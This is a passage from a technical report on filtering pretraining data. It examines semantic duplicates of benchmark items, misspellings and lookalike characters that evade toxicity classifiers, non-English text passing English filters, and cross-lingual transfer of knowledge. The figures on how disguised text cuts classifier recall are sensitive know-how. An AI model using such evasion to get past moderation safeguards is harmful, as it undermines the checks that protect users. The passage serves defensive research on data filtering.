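Few of the duplicates were ordinary paraphrases. A language model sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type and classed only 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP pairs as the same problem reworded in the same language. The largest group, 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP, had different problem statements but relied on the same algorithm. For instance, one MBPP task is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. A programmer who can solve the training problem needs only a small adjustment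 to solve the MBPP task.

### Training on duplicates at the natural rate

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much such duplicates raise a model's score. They estimated the natural rate from the MBPP search, where 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates of a given test item:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

They applied this rate to the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of long stories with a logical solution. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR in the post-training data or the pretraining sample, so the researchers controlled how many the models saw in fine-tuning. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. They held out the other 125 mysteries and included no duplicates of them.

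After ten passes over the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points higher on the held-out mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. In a separate experiment with a much higher concentration of duplicates, Olmo 3 improved from 66% to between 86% and 88%. When trained instead on the most similar non-duplicates in the corpus, it scored between 65% and 69%, so similarity alone did not produce the gain.

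The rate of 4 in 10,000 is natural for a single test item, but the experiment duplicated 125 items at once, so MuSR material made up 5% of the training set. The rate came from beginners' programming tasks, which are probably far more common online than murder mysteries with a logical solution. Olmo 3 showed no gain on held-out mysteries after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The results are good evidence that semantic duplicates can raise scores even when duplicates of each item are a small share of the training data, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in pretraining, where a model sees far more data and usually repeats it less.

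### What carries over to a filter for a whole subject

String matching also fails as a subject filter, because it treats two texts with no shared n-grams as unrelated whatever they are about. The removal rates in the table apply only to decontamination, which deletes text that matches a fixed set of test items. A subject filter doesn't need an original to match. A blocklist for cardiology would flag a new article on platelet aggregation and myocardial infarction even if it shared no long n-gram with any known text. The 6.5% figure is therefore not a measure of a blocklist's or classifier's recall on paraphrased documents.

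The programming tasks also limit the comparison. Many different problems need the same algorithm, which is why duplicates were so easy to find and why practice on some MuSR mysteries helped with others. Facts overlap less, so a leaflet on aspirin that survives the filter may teach the model about aspirin but won't teach it how to treat measles. Yang and colleagues found a much lower rate of duplicates for MMLU, which is consistent with this, although they used different corpora and a narrower definition of a duplicate.

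The study's detection method is useful beyond test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller models on the judge's labels, and these found 89% of the duplicates for MBPP and 84% for CodeForces, with precision of about 97% for both. But a quarter of the pairs in that check were duplicates. Duplicates are much rarer in a real corpus, so even a low false positive rate would produce more false positives than correct detections unless an earlier step narrowed the search. Applying the same approach to a subject filter would mean training on lay and outdated descriptions as well as papers.

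### Disguised spelling, coded words and encoded text

A misspelled term avoids an exact match just as a paraphrase does, but it can also cause a classifier to make mistakes. Most language models process text as words and common fragments of words. An unusual spelling breaks a familiar word into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data, so the model may no longer recognise the word's meaning.

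The measurements here come from toxicity detection, where people often disguise words to get past moderators. *NoisyHate* (2023) uses misspellings that real users wrote. All its examples are toxic, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, caught 81.4% of the comments in normal spelling and 67.2% of the disguised versions. A version of the language model RoBERTa caught the most in normal spelling, 91.5%, but it caught at most 55.7% of the disguised versions, fewer than Perspective.

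*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) compares commercial services, general language models and specialised detectors on several kinds of disguised text. Accuracy fell by 10.41 to 44.54 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation service was right 50.77% of the time, close to guessing, on text containing lookalike characters. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) cites earlier work in which changed characters and distracting additions cut the recall of some detectors by more than half.

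A model that reads individual characters instead of word fragments can reduce the problem. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes one, which its developers tested on comments where they had replaced up to half the letters with substitutes a person could still read. They had not trained the model on such text. According to *Critical Perspectives*, the model beat every other model they tested at each level of disguise. However, the developers designed the test themselves and used a program to generate the substitutions. The losses in *NoisyHate* suggest that misspellings by real users remain difficult.

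These figures probably overstate the problem for a filter aimed at factual knowledge. People who post insults have a reason to hide them from moderators, but medical textbook writers want readers to find the right page. Most odd spellings in factual text are accidents, such as typing errors or mistakes made when software converts a scanned page. A comment may also contain only one telling word, whereas a chapter on heart disease contains hundreds, so a blocklist or classifier could still recognise it if a few were misspelled. The risk is greater for short posts and for communities that expect moderation.

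Coded vocabulary is harder to handle because every word may be spelled correctly. A group gives an ordinary word a private meaning, and a blocklist can't include that word without flagging its normal uses. A classifier can sometimes infer the private meaning from context, but not if it was trained before the usage arose and the passage gives no other clue. Workplace slang has the same effect, although its users aren't trying to hide anything. For example, hospital staff say "lytes" for electrolytes, and a list built from published papers may well lack the word.

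Encoded text contains no recognisable words. Email software, for example, converts attachments into long strings of letters and digits. A blocklist of ordinary terms can't identify the subject of such a string, and a classifier trained on prose is unlikely to. But a program can easily detect that the string isn't prose, so a developer can remove it without decoding it, though this also removes some harmless data.

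## How non-English text enters a corpus and passes an English filter

A paraphrase usually keeps a few words of the original, but a translation may keep only names and numbers. Developers who train on English text try to discard pages in other languages before any subject filter runs. Some of these pages still get through, and every later step in the pipeline, including the blocklist, can miss a German page about heart attacks.

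### Why a language check lets foreign text in

Developers sort web pages with a language identification program, which guesses the language of a text and gives a confidence score. For an English corpus, they keep the pages whose English score is above a threshold. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular programs, partly on web text in 109 languages that volunteers had labelled by hand. None of the programs did well on every kind of text. Earlier tests, which mostly use clean, professionally translated text, had overestimated the programs' accuracy on web pages for many languages. For many less common languages, the programs were trained mainly on religious texts.

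The researchers used a language identification program to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mistook too many lines in these languages for English. In a pretraining pipeline, the same mistake would let such lines into an English corpus.

A page can also contain several languages, but developers who filter whole pages use only one language label for each. If someone posts a German answer about heart attacks in a long English forum thread, the thread is labeled English and the answer stays in the corpus. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that about 2% of documents in a multilingual web corpus contain more than one language. A developer could remove them all, but models trained without them were much worse at translation.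 Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8, although performance on other tasks suffered little.

Non-English passages can be as short as a quoted sentence. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found text that switches between languages in FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus filtered for educational value. Such passages can pass both a language check and a quality filter.

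Romanised text is text in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script. For example, many Hindi speakers type "dil ka daura" for a heart attack instead of using Devanagari. A language identification program trained on Hindi only in Devanagari has no correct label for this text, so it has to choose among the languages it was trained on in Latin letters. It may choose English if the page contains many English loanwords.

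Raising the threshold would keep out more foreign text, but it would also remove more English. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, tested the corpus's language filter on spoken and written English from nine countries to estimate how much of each country's English the filter would wrongly discard.

### How much foreign text an English corpus contains

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured how much non-English text six widely used English corpora contain. They ran a language identification program on every line of five corpora and on 14% of the sixth, C4, and counted a line as non-English if the program gave another language a score above 0.6. Non-English text made up 0.78% of the training data for the language model RoBERTa and 0.22% of the data for another, T5. These shares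 are small, but the corpora are very large, and the estimates for individual corpora ranged from about 300,000 to 406 million non-English tokens. C4 contained non-English text even though its developers had used a classifier to exclude it.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In the C4 sample, 169 lines were entirely in another language, 22 mixed English with another language, 4 contained a phrase and its translation, and 4 were plain errors. The program did worse on a corpus of stories, where 55 of the 200 flagged lines were ordinary English, many of them snippets of dialogue. The researchers read only flagged lines, so their totals leave out any short foreign phrase in a line that the program classified as English.

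Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found much less foreign text in the training data of the Goldfish models, which are small models each trained on a single language. They ran a newer language identification program on 5,000 lines from each language's corpus. It labelled 99.7% of the lines in the English corpus as English, and none as another language with a confidence of at least 0.9. In the other eight languages of their main analysis, at most 0.1% of lines were English. The corpora for less common languages were less clean, and the Swahili one was 1.54% English.

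These results may be closer than they look. The remaining 0.3% of lines in the English corpus, about 15, got another label, but with a confidence below 0.9, and some might have passed the older study's 0.6 threshold. A sample of 5,000 lines is also too small to rule out a low rate of foreign text. If 0.06% of all lines were foreign, a random sample of 5,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, 0.06% is 300 million tokens.

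The following example uses assumed rates to estimate how much target knowledge this could involve. Suppose that 0.2% of a 500-billion-token corpus is not English, and that one in 10,000 of those foreign tokens belongs to text with target knowledge:

foreign tokens = 0.002 × 500 billion = 1 billion

target tokens = 1 billion / 10,000 = 100,000

In English, 100,000 tokens would be roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. Other languages usually need more tokens per word. RoBERTa's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, uses an average of 2.59 tokens per Basque word, so 100,000 tokens of Basque would be about 39,000 words. The target share is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, since the foreign text in an English corpus isn't a random sample of the web. The example also doesn't show how much a model would learn from this text or whether it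 could use what it learned in English.

### What the later steps do with a foreign page

After the language check, many developers run a quality filter, which scores how informative or well written each page is and keeps the best ones. An English quality filter may discard a German page because the language is unfamiliar. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) found that even a quality classifier built for many languages gives lower scores in languages outside its training data. This helps the developer only by accident. Quality filters are meant to keep clear explanations, so one that handles German well would probably let through a clear German explanation of how clots cause heart attacks.

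Suppose the next step is a cardiology blocklist that includes "myocardial infarction" and "clopidogrel" (a drug that prevents clots), and the program ignores capitalization and flags any page with two listed terms. The table shows what the program would find on pages that use both terms in the page's own language.

| Page | "Myocardial infarction" | "Clopidogrel" | Listed terms found |
|---|---|---|---|
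| English | myocardial infarction | clopidogrel | 2 |
| German | Myokardinfarkt | Clopidogrel | 1 |
| Spanish | infarto de miocardio | clopidogrel | 1 |
| Polish | zawał mięśnia sercowego | klopidogrel | 0 |
| Russian | инфаркт миокарда | клопидогрел | 0 |

Only the English page contains two listed terms, enough for removal. The German and Spanish pages each contain one, because many drug names are international, as are Latin species names like the one on O'Brien and colleagues' list. A German article that mentions a second listed drug would be removed. Research papers in other languages often have an English abstract and cite English titles, so they tend to contain more listed terms. An English blocklist should therefore catch a fair number of foreign-language research papers but miss most foreign-language patient leaflets and forum posts.

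In a two-stage filter, pages that the blocklist misses never reach the classifier. Even if a German page did reach it, a classifier trained only on English, like that of O'Brien and colleagues, could wrongly flag the page or wrongly pass it, and the developer can't tell which error is more common without testing the classifier on German text.

### Recall by language in OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Few developers publish recall by language, but OpenAI has for Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information such as names, addresses and passwords so that other software can remove it. OpenAI lists preparing training corpora among the model's uses. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for 19 languages across three tests.

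On a public benchmark, the filter's recall was 0.965 in English and German, 0.969 in French, 0.968 in Spanish, 0.959 in Italian and 0.937 in Dutch. De Bourcy and colleagues then had language models write test examples in 13 other languages that were rare in or absent from the filter's synthetic training data. One set roughly followed the benchmark's format, and the other used simple sentences with a clue just before the personal detail, such as "This is my home landline number" followed by the number.

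| Language | Recall, benchmark format | Recall, clue first |
|---|---|---|
| English | not tested | 0.956 |
| Portuguese | 0.931 | 0.760 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.921 | 0.786 |
| Indonesian | 0.897 | 0.718 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.793 |
| Hindi | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| Korean | 0.887 | 0.821 |
| Turkish | 0.883 | 0.715 |
| Urdu | 0.877 | 0.759 |
| Bengali | 0.875 | 0.741 |
| Japanese | 0.866 | 0.758 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0.856 | 0.719 |
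| Western Punjabi | 0.853 | not tested |
| Hausa | 0.801 | not tested |

In the clue-first test, the filter missed 4.4% of the personal information in English and 28.5% in Turkish. The true gap may be smaller, because elsewhere the model card gives an English recall of 0.863 (13.7% missed) for what appear to be the same 1,181 examples, perhaps calculated differently. Recall in every other language was still below 0.863.

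Measured recall depends on the choice of test as much as on the language. Recall in Turkish is 0.883 in one column and 0.715 in the other, so a developer who ran only the first test would expect less than half as many misses as occurred on the second. A single recall figure for a language can therefore mislead, as can a single figure for a whole corpus.

A subject filter could do better or worse than this. Email addresses and phone numbers look much the same in every language, which makes part of Privacy Filter's task easier than recognising an explanation of heart disease in Hausa. But Privacy Filter has to find each detail, while a subject filter can remove a long page because of one telling passage. The figures don't measure a subject filter's recall, but they are a good reason not to assume that recall measured in English holds for other languages.

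### Corpora that are multilingual on purpose

The foreign text discussed so far enters a corpus by accident and makes up a fraction of 1% of it. Developers who want a multilingual model include such text deliberately, and it may then be a large share of the corpus. FineWeb 2, a widely used web corpus, covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script. The nine-language toxicity filter described earlier would leave nearly all of them unchecked, although the largest languages account for most of the text.

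Here, a page stays in the corpus whatever its language label, but a labeling error may change which filter checks it. If the program labels an Irish page as English, the page goes to the English filter, and an Irish filter would never check it.

Some multilingual text comes from machine translation. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents (roughly 100 billion tokens) into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. Developers have good reason to use this text, because in five European languages, models trained on it matched models trained on native web text with about 72% fewer training tokens. Native text was still better for Norwegian idioms and local knowledge.

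Idahl and colleagues drew the English documents at random from a high-quality collection. If one of those documents contains target knowledge, up to 36 translations of it do too. Some languages have versions from two or three translation systems, so a developer who used every version could have up to 57 copies. Ordinary deduplication won't detect these semantic duplicates.

A developer can avoid most of this by filtering the English documents before translating them:

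surviving translations = (target documents in the source) × (1 − recall in English) × (number of languages)

If an English filter with a recall of 0.98 is applied to 1,000 target documents, 20 survive, and translating them into 36 languages produces 720 translations. If the developer instead translated everything first and then ran a filter with a recall of only 0.10 on non-English text, the invented figure used earlier, 32,400 of the 36,000 translations would survive. Running that weak filter after the English one would reduce the 720 translations only to 648.

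The 20 missed documents are a problem because each is also missed in every language it was translated into. However, MultiSynt/MT records which English document each translation came from, so a developer who later finds a missed document can look up and remove every version of it. This no longer works once somebody posts the translations online and a crawler collects them as ordinary web pages. Idahl and colleagues warn that their corpus may enter future web crawls this way.

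FineTranslations is a corpus of text translated into English from more than 500 languages. An English filter would work better on this text after translation than before. But a developer who added these translations to an already filtered English corpus without checking them would bring in documents the filter had never scored.

### Three ways to cover other languages

Developers can translate each page into English and run their existing English filter on the result, which requires no labelled examples in other languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach on toxic text in 16 languages. In 12 of them, the same classifier gave better results on translated text than on the original. Translating first also often gave better results where no fine-tuned classifier was available.

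Translation errors carry over into the classifier's decision. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms as particular weak points, and notes that a translation system can hide toxic content or introduce it. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had a language model screen requests for private data. It blocked 76.7% of the requests in Swahili, but only 71.3% when the same model translated them first.

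The main obstacle to translating a whole pretraining corpus is the amount of computation required. Sabolčec and colleagues translated about 5 million web documents into English with a 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 750 hours on H100 graphics processors. Their sample was 0.1% of the text in 100 languages, so translating all of it would take about 750,000 hours, more than 20 times the processor time they used to train all the language models in their study. Idahl and colleagues also used much smaller translation systems, with 75 to 230 million parameters. A rough translation from one of these may be enough to identify a document's subject, but it could garble the technical terms the filter relies on.

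Training one classifier per language avoids translating the corpus and lets the developer choose a threshold for each language. But it requires labelled examples in every language, and for a specialised subject these may hardly exist outside the largest languages. Earlier work that Sabolčec and colleagues use for comparison built such quality classifiers for 20 languages, but few teams could do the same for hundreds.

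A single classifier can cover many languages if it works on multilingual embeddings, which are meant to be similar for texts with the same meaning in different languages. Sabolčec and colleagues built one from their 5 million translated documents. An English quality classifier scored each translation, and they trained a small network to predict that score from the embedding of the original text. They had to translate only this sample, because the finished classifier scores pages in the original language. One of their two embedding models supports more than 1,800 combinations of language and script.

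To compare the methods, the researchers trained language models with 1 billion parameters on the data each method selected. The average benchmark score was 0.385 without a quality classifier, 0.409 with the per-language classifiers, and 0.409 or 0.414 with their own shared classifier, depending on which English classifier they started from. A version trained only on English text was also competitive. Quality judgements evidently carry over well between languages, and one shared classifier can match 20 separate ones.

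This is weaker evidence for a subject filter than it may seem. When a quality filter discards a good page, the benchmark average hardly changes because many similar pages remain, but a model may learn a complete fact from one page that a subject filter misses. Sabolčec and colleagues did not measure recall on rare documents and leave other kinds of filter, such as toxicity filters, to future work.

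Lower scores in unfamiliar languages make a quality filter remove more pages but make a subject filter keep more. A threshold that works in English could therefore let through most of the target documents in Basque, even if the classifier correctly ranks them above harmless Basque pages. The developer would need a lower threshold for Basque, and setting one requires some Basque documents that a person or a reliable model has checked.

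Finding enough examples is harder for a subject classifier than for a quality classifier, because every page has some level of quality but few contain the target knowledge. If one document in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 5 million documents would include about 500 examples, an average of five for each of 100 languages. A developer could translate labelled English documents instead, but Idahl and colleagues note that machine translations tend to have a narrower vocabulary and English-style phrasing. A classifier trained on them might therefore still miss pages by native writers. At least the test set should consist of pages that people wrote in the language.

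A developer could also combine the methods by running a multilingual classifier over the whole corpus with a low threshold and translating only the pages it flags. If it flagged 5% of them, translation would take about 37,500 hours instead of 750,000, assuming the flagged pages are of average length. The English filter would then return many of the harmless ones to the corpus. The combined filter could not catch harmful pages that the classifier missed, so the classifier's threshold would have to be low enough for the languages in which it is weakest.

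## Whether knowledge read in one language can be used in another

A model that trains on a German page about heart attacks may learn something it can use to answer questions in German. Whether the page also helps someone who asks in English depends on cross-lingual transfer, a model's ability to use in one language what it learned from text in another. A German page that the filter misses matters mainly to people who ask in German if transfer is weak, but it is almost as serious a gap as an English page if transfer is strong.

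In the invented example of 10,000 target documents, the filter missed 540 non-English documents and 180 documents of English prose. If all of them are otherwise equally informative, the non-English documents add more to what the model knows in English only if each adds more than a third as much as an English one (180 / 540). Some published estimates of transfer are above a third and others are below it, though they don't all measure the same thing.

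### Shared or separate storage

On one account, a model stores a fact in a form that doesn't depend on language. Training it on German text stating that aspirin helps prevent a second heart attack would change the same parameters it uses to answer in English. On the other account, the model stores the fact as a link between particular tokens. German and English mostly use different tokens, so the model would have to learn the fact again in English.

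Some of the best evidence that different languages lead to similar representations comes from models trained separately. Zhou and colleagues compared the internal states of English and German models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. They used translated sentence pairs to fit a rotation that maps English states onto German ones. They took the English model's state partway through a question about a country's capital, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. The states matched more closely for related languages and for models trained on more text.

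However, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that similar structure is not enough for transfer. They measured how much an exposure to a fact in one language helps a model recall it in another, as a percentage of how much an exposure in the second language helps. In one experiment both "languages" were English, but each token had a different number in the second copy, so the model's input didn't show that the two copies used the same words. Transfer was −2.6%, which the researchers read as none, since noise can push an estimate slightly below zero. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better, at −1.5%.

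The two copies had developed similar internal structures, as in Zhou and colleagues' models, but the model had not learned which tokens corresponded. Zhou and colleagues supplied that correspondence from translated sentences. Gaber and colleagues supplied part of it by making each pair of matching tokens share half of their embedding, which raised transfer to 82.7%. Transfer was only 8.6% when the tokens shared a fifth of their embedding.

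A model can store facts separately for each language or in a form the languages share, depending on its training data. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models (about 2 million parameters) on invented languages and facts about people's births and deaths. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that transferred well had developed shared representations early in training.

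Blum and colleagues found that representations tend to separate by language when the language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer. Spanish texts, for instance, mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can improve its guesses by tracking the language before it has learned any individual fact. Stating more of the facts in both languages led to shared representations. Making each answer equally common in both languages also improved transfer, even when no fact appeared in both.

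### Models trained on translated test questions

Research on benchmark contamination provides striking evidence that knowledge crosses languages. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test questions and answers of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, into seven languages. They trained two multilingual models separately on each translation, with 36 passes over the data, and then tested them on the English original. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the same model without this training.

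| Language of the test questions in training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 34.2 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Italian | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| French | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| German | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Chinese | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Japanese | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Yao and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement of 5 to 10 points. The average over the seven translations is close to that, at 9 points for Llama and 10.5 for Qwen, but individual gains range from 1.4 to 17.4. Gains averaged 12 to 15 points for European languages and 4 to 5 for Asian languages, though German was a surprising exception for Llama. Translation quality may explain some of the variation, since the researchers translated the text with Llama 3 8B itself.

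Training on the Spanish translations gave nearly half the gain of training on the English questions. This comparison overstates the transfer, because the models trained on English scored about 98% and could hardly improve further. With fewer passes over the data, the advantage of English might have been larger.

It is also doubtful that the models learned the underlying facts. Yao and colleagues made an easier version of the English test by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the questions should do better on it, because most of the wrong options are now obviously irrelevant. The untouched Llama improved from 63.8% to 90.1%. The version trained on Spanish questions fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and the version trained on French questions fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. Every model trained on a translation did worse on the easier test than the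 untouched model. They had apparently learned to recognise certain options as correct answers, which doesn't work when all four options are correct answers to some question. This recognition carried over from Spanish to English, but it's much less useful than knowing the facts.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment in Arabic. They fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions in Arabic translation. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. English accuracy rose with each increase in the share of test questions for all four models.

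| Model | No Arabic test questions | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

Some of these gains probably have little to do with the content of the questions. Llama gained 4.9 points after training on a tenth of them. If it had improved only on those questions, it could have gained at most 6.7 points (10% of the 66.8% it had got wrong), so it would have learned nearly three quarters of the answers it was missing. But after training on all the questions, it gained only 9.9 of a possible 66.8 points, or about 15%. A better explanation is that extra practice on multiple-choice questions helped, whatever they were about. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it also had room to improve without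 learning any facts. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the models with more Arabic questions also had more training overall, and that their setup doesn't reproduce how leaks arise in pretraining. Mistral's late jump of 9 points is harder to explain this way and may well reflect transfer from Arabic.

Both studies show that checks for contamination can fail. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce the answer options from memory. Llama scored 73% after training on the English questions but at most 5% after training on any translation, lower than the 10% it scored with no such training. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect contamination from unusually confident predictions, but this did no better than chance on MMLU.

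They then tested whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose with exposure for all four models, from 27% to 85% in Gemma's case. Gemma still answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of its matching answers were probably wrong. Translated tests are common enough that accidental contamination is plausible. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 242 multilingual test datasets and found that 56% of their language versions were translations from English.

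### Understanding the question without finding the answer

Tests on facts that are well known in only one language give less dramatic results. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, wrote 384 questions from articles that exist in only one of 12 language versions of Wikipedia. Of the 12, only the German version has an article on Tobias Meister, for example, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers asked each question in all 12 languages and calculated a transfer score, the share of the facts a model knew in the original language that it could also give in another.

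The best scores were 67.0% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Four open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 17.2% and 40.3%. The scores may overstate transfer, because a fact without an English Wikipedia article can still appear elsewhere on the English web. Still, two thirds is a high score if the goal is to keep knowledge out of a model, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro were the strong models of early 2025.

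A model that fails such a question may have understood it, and may even be able to give the fact in German but not when asked in English. This is an intermediate case between shared and separate storage. Goldman and colleagues tested for it by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% without a hint, 70.0% when the prompt named the language the fact came from, and 75.8% when it included the title of the original article. When the prompt included the original passage, the score was 96.0%. The model could therefore read the source language and answer in the other one, and in most of the failures it had trouble recalling the fact. The improvement from naming the language suggests that the model had some of the missing facts but couldn't recall them from the question alone. A title can also help by giving away part of the answer.

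*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, adds evidence from 15 models. GPT-4 scored 81.8% on MMLU in English but 68.6% when the question and the four options were each in a randomly chosen language. Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of this drop, because models evidently tended to avoid the option that looked different. They did worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and better than in plain English when only a wrong option was. Models also did better when only the question was translated than when everything was, which suggests they could understand a foreign question and still benefit from English options.

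Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text that mixes languages reduced these gaps, even when the text had nothing to do with the test. If the models already had the knowledge, this training only made it easier to reach. A developer who tests a filtered model in English could therefore conclude that it lacks the target knowledge, even though it can give the same facts in German, or could give them in English after some harmless further training. A user can also overcome the language gap with an ordinary translation tool.

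### Facts that researchers placed in one language only

Nobody outside the company that trained an existing model can be sure which languages a fact appeared in during training. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by controlling the training data.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining an English model of 572 million parameters on Persian text. They first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the people or things concerned in 500 chosen facts, such as the city where Albert Einstein died. The model then had to choose the right completion of a Persian sentence from five plausible candidates. It succeeded on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. Before any Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Some knowledge transferred, but the model trained on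 the full Persian corpus got 59.7% of the facts it knew in English right.

Their experiment also tested a narrower filter that removed only sentences naming both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. This filter lowered Persian accuracy from 46.6% to 40.0%, while removing every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered it to 32.4%. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned the facts from neighbouring sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference.

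Oji and colleagues measured transfer from English into Persian, whereas a leak through an English filter would go the other way. Gaber and colleagues measured both directions, and their main experiment is very similar to a leak. They invented 2,048 facts, for instance that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in each language. They added these to the training data of models they pretrained from scratch, half on English and half on Arabic or Russian. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. One group of facts, for example, appeared 100 times in Arabic and never in English. The researchers then fitted a line to the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

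accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (English exposures) + β₂ × (Arabic exposures)

value of an Arabic exposure = 100 × β₂ / β₁

They did the same for questions in the other language and averaged the two values. For English and Arabic, the result was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% at the smaller size. At 5.9%, 1,000 exposures in one language are equivalent to about 59 in the other, and at 0.9%, to 9. These conversions are rough because accuracy rises quickly over the first exposures and then levels off, while the conversions assume a straight line.

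### What makes transfer more likely

Facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script. On Goldman and colleagues' questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro could use in Indonesian every fact it knew in German, but it could use in Japanese only 23.5% of the facts it knew in Portuguese. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but also uses the Latin alphabet. The advantage of European languages in Yao and colleagues' results fits this pattern.

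Gaber and colleagues' experiments suggest that transfer depends on the languages sharing tokens with the same meaning, rather than on the letters themselves. Rewriting the Arabic text in Latin letters left transfer at about zero (−0.3%). Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised it from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same change raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. Pairing Arabic and English words at random gave only 3.0%. Related languages share many tokens with the same meaning, and even unrelated languages with the same alphabet often spell names alike.

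Shared names probably explain much of the difference between the controlled studies. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, the names of people and cities were identical in both languages, and some models reached perfect transfer. Gaber and colleagues rewrote the names in each script so that they had no tokens in common. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that in the language model OLMo-7B, transfer from English helped with some facts that were rare in other languages, especially facts that involve names.

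The words that help a fact transfer between languages, such as the drug name "clopidogrel" in the cardiology example, are often ones an English blocklist can catch. Pages that contain no listed terms may therefore be the least useful to English users. But the German page in that example still passed the filter with one listed term, and it is a good candidate for transfer.

Transfer also depends on how often the model has read about something. In Oji and colleagues' study, facts about people and things mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English data hardly transferred. For those mentioned 100,000 to 10 million times, the model correctly recalled in Persian 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* likewise identifies frequency as the main influence on whether OLMo-7B recalls a fact, whatever the language.

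The evidence on model size is mixed. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, Goldman and colleagues found that the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. Gaber and colleagues' larger model had a higher value per exposure, but it also trained on about 20 times as much text, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone. Bigger models also learn more facts from foreign-language text, so even if the share that transfers stays the same, more facts become available in English.

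### Which experiment is closest to a filter leak

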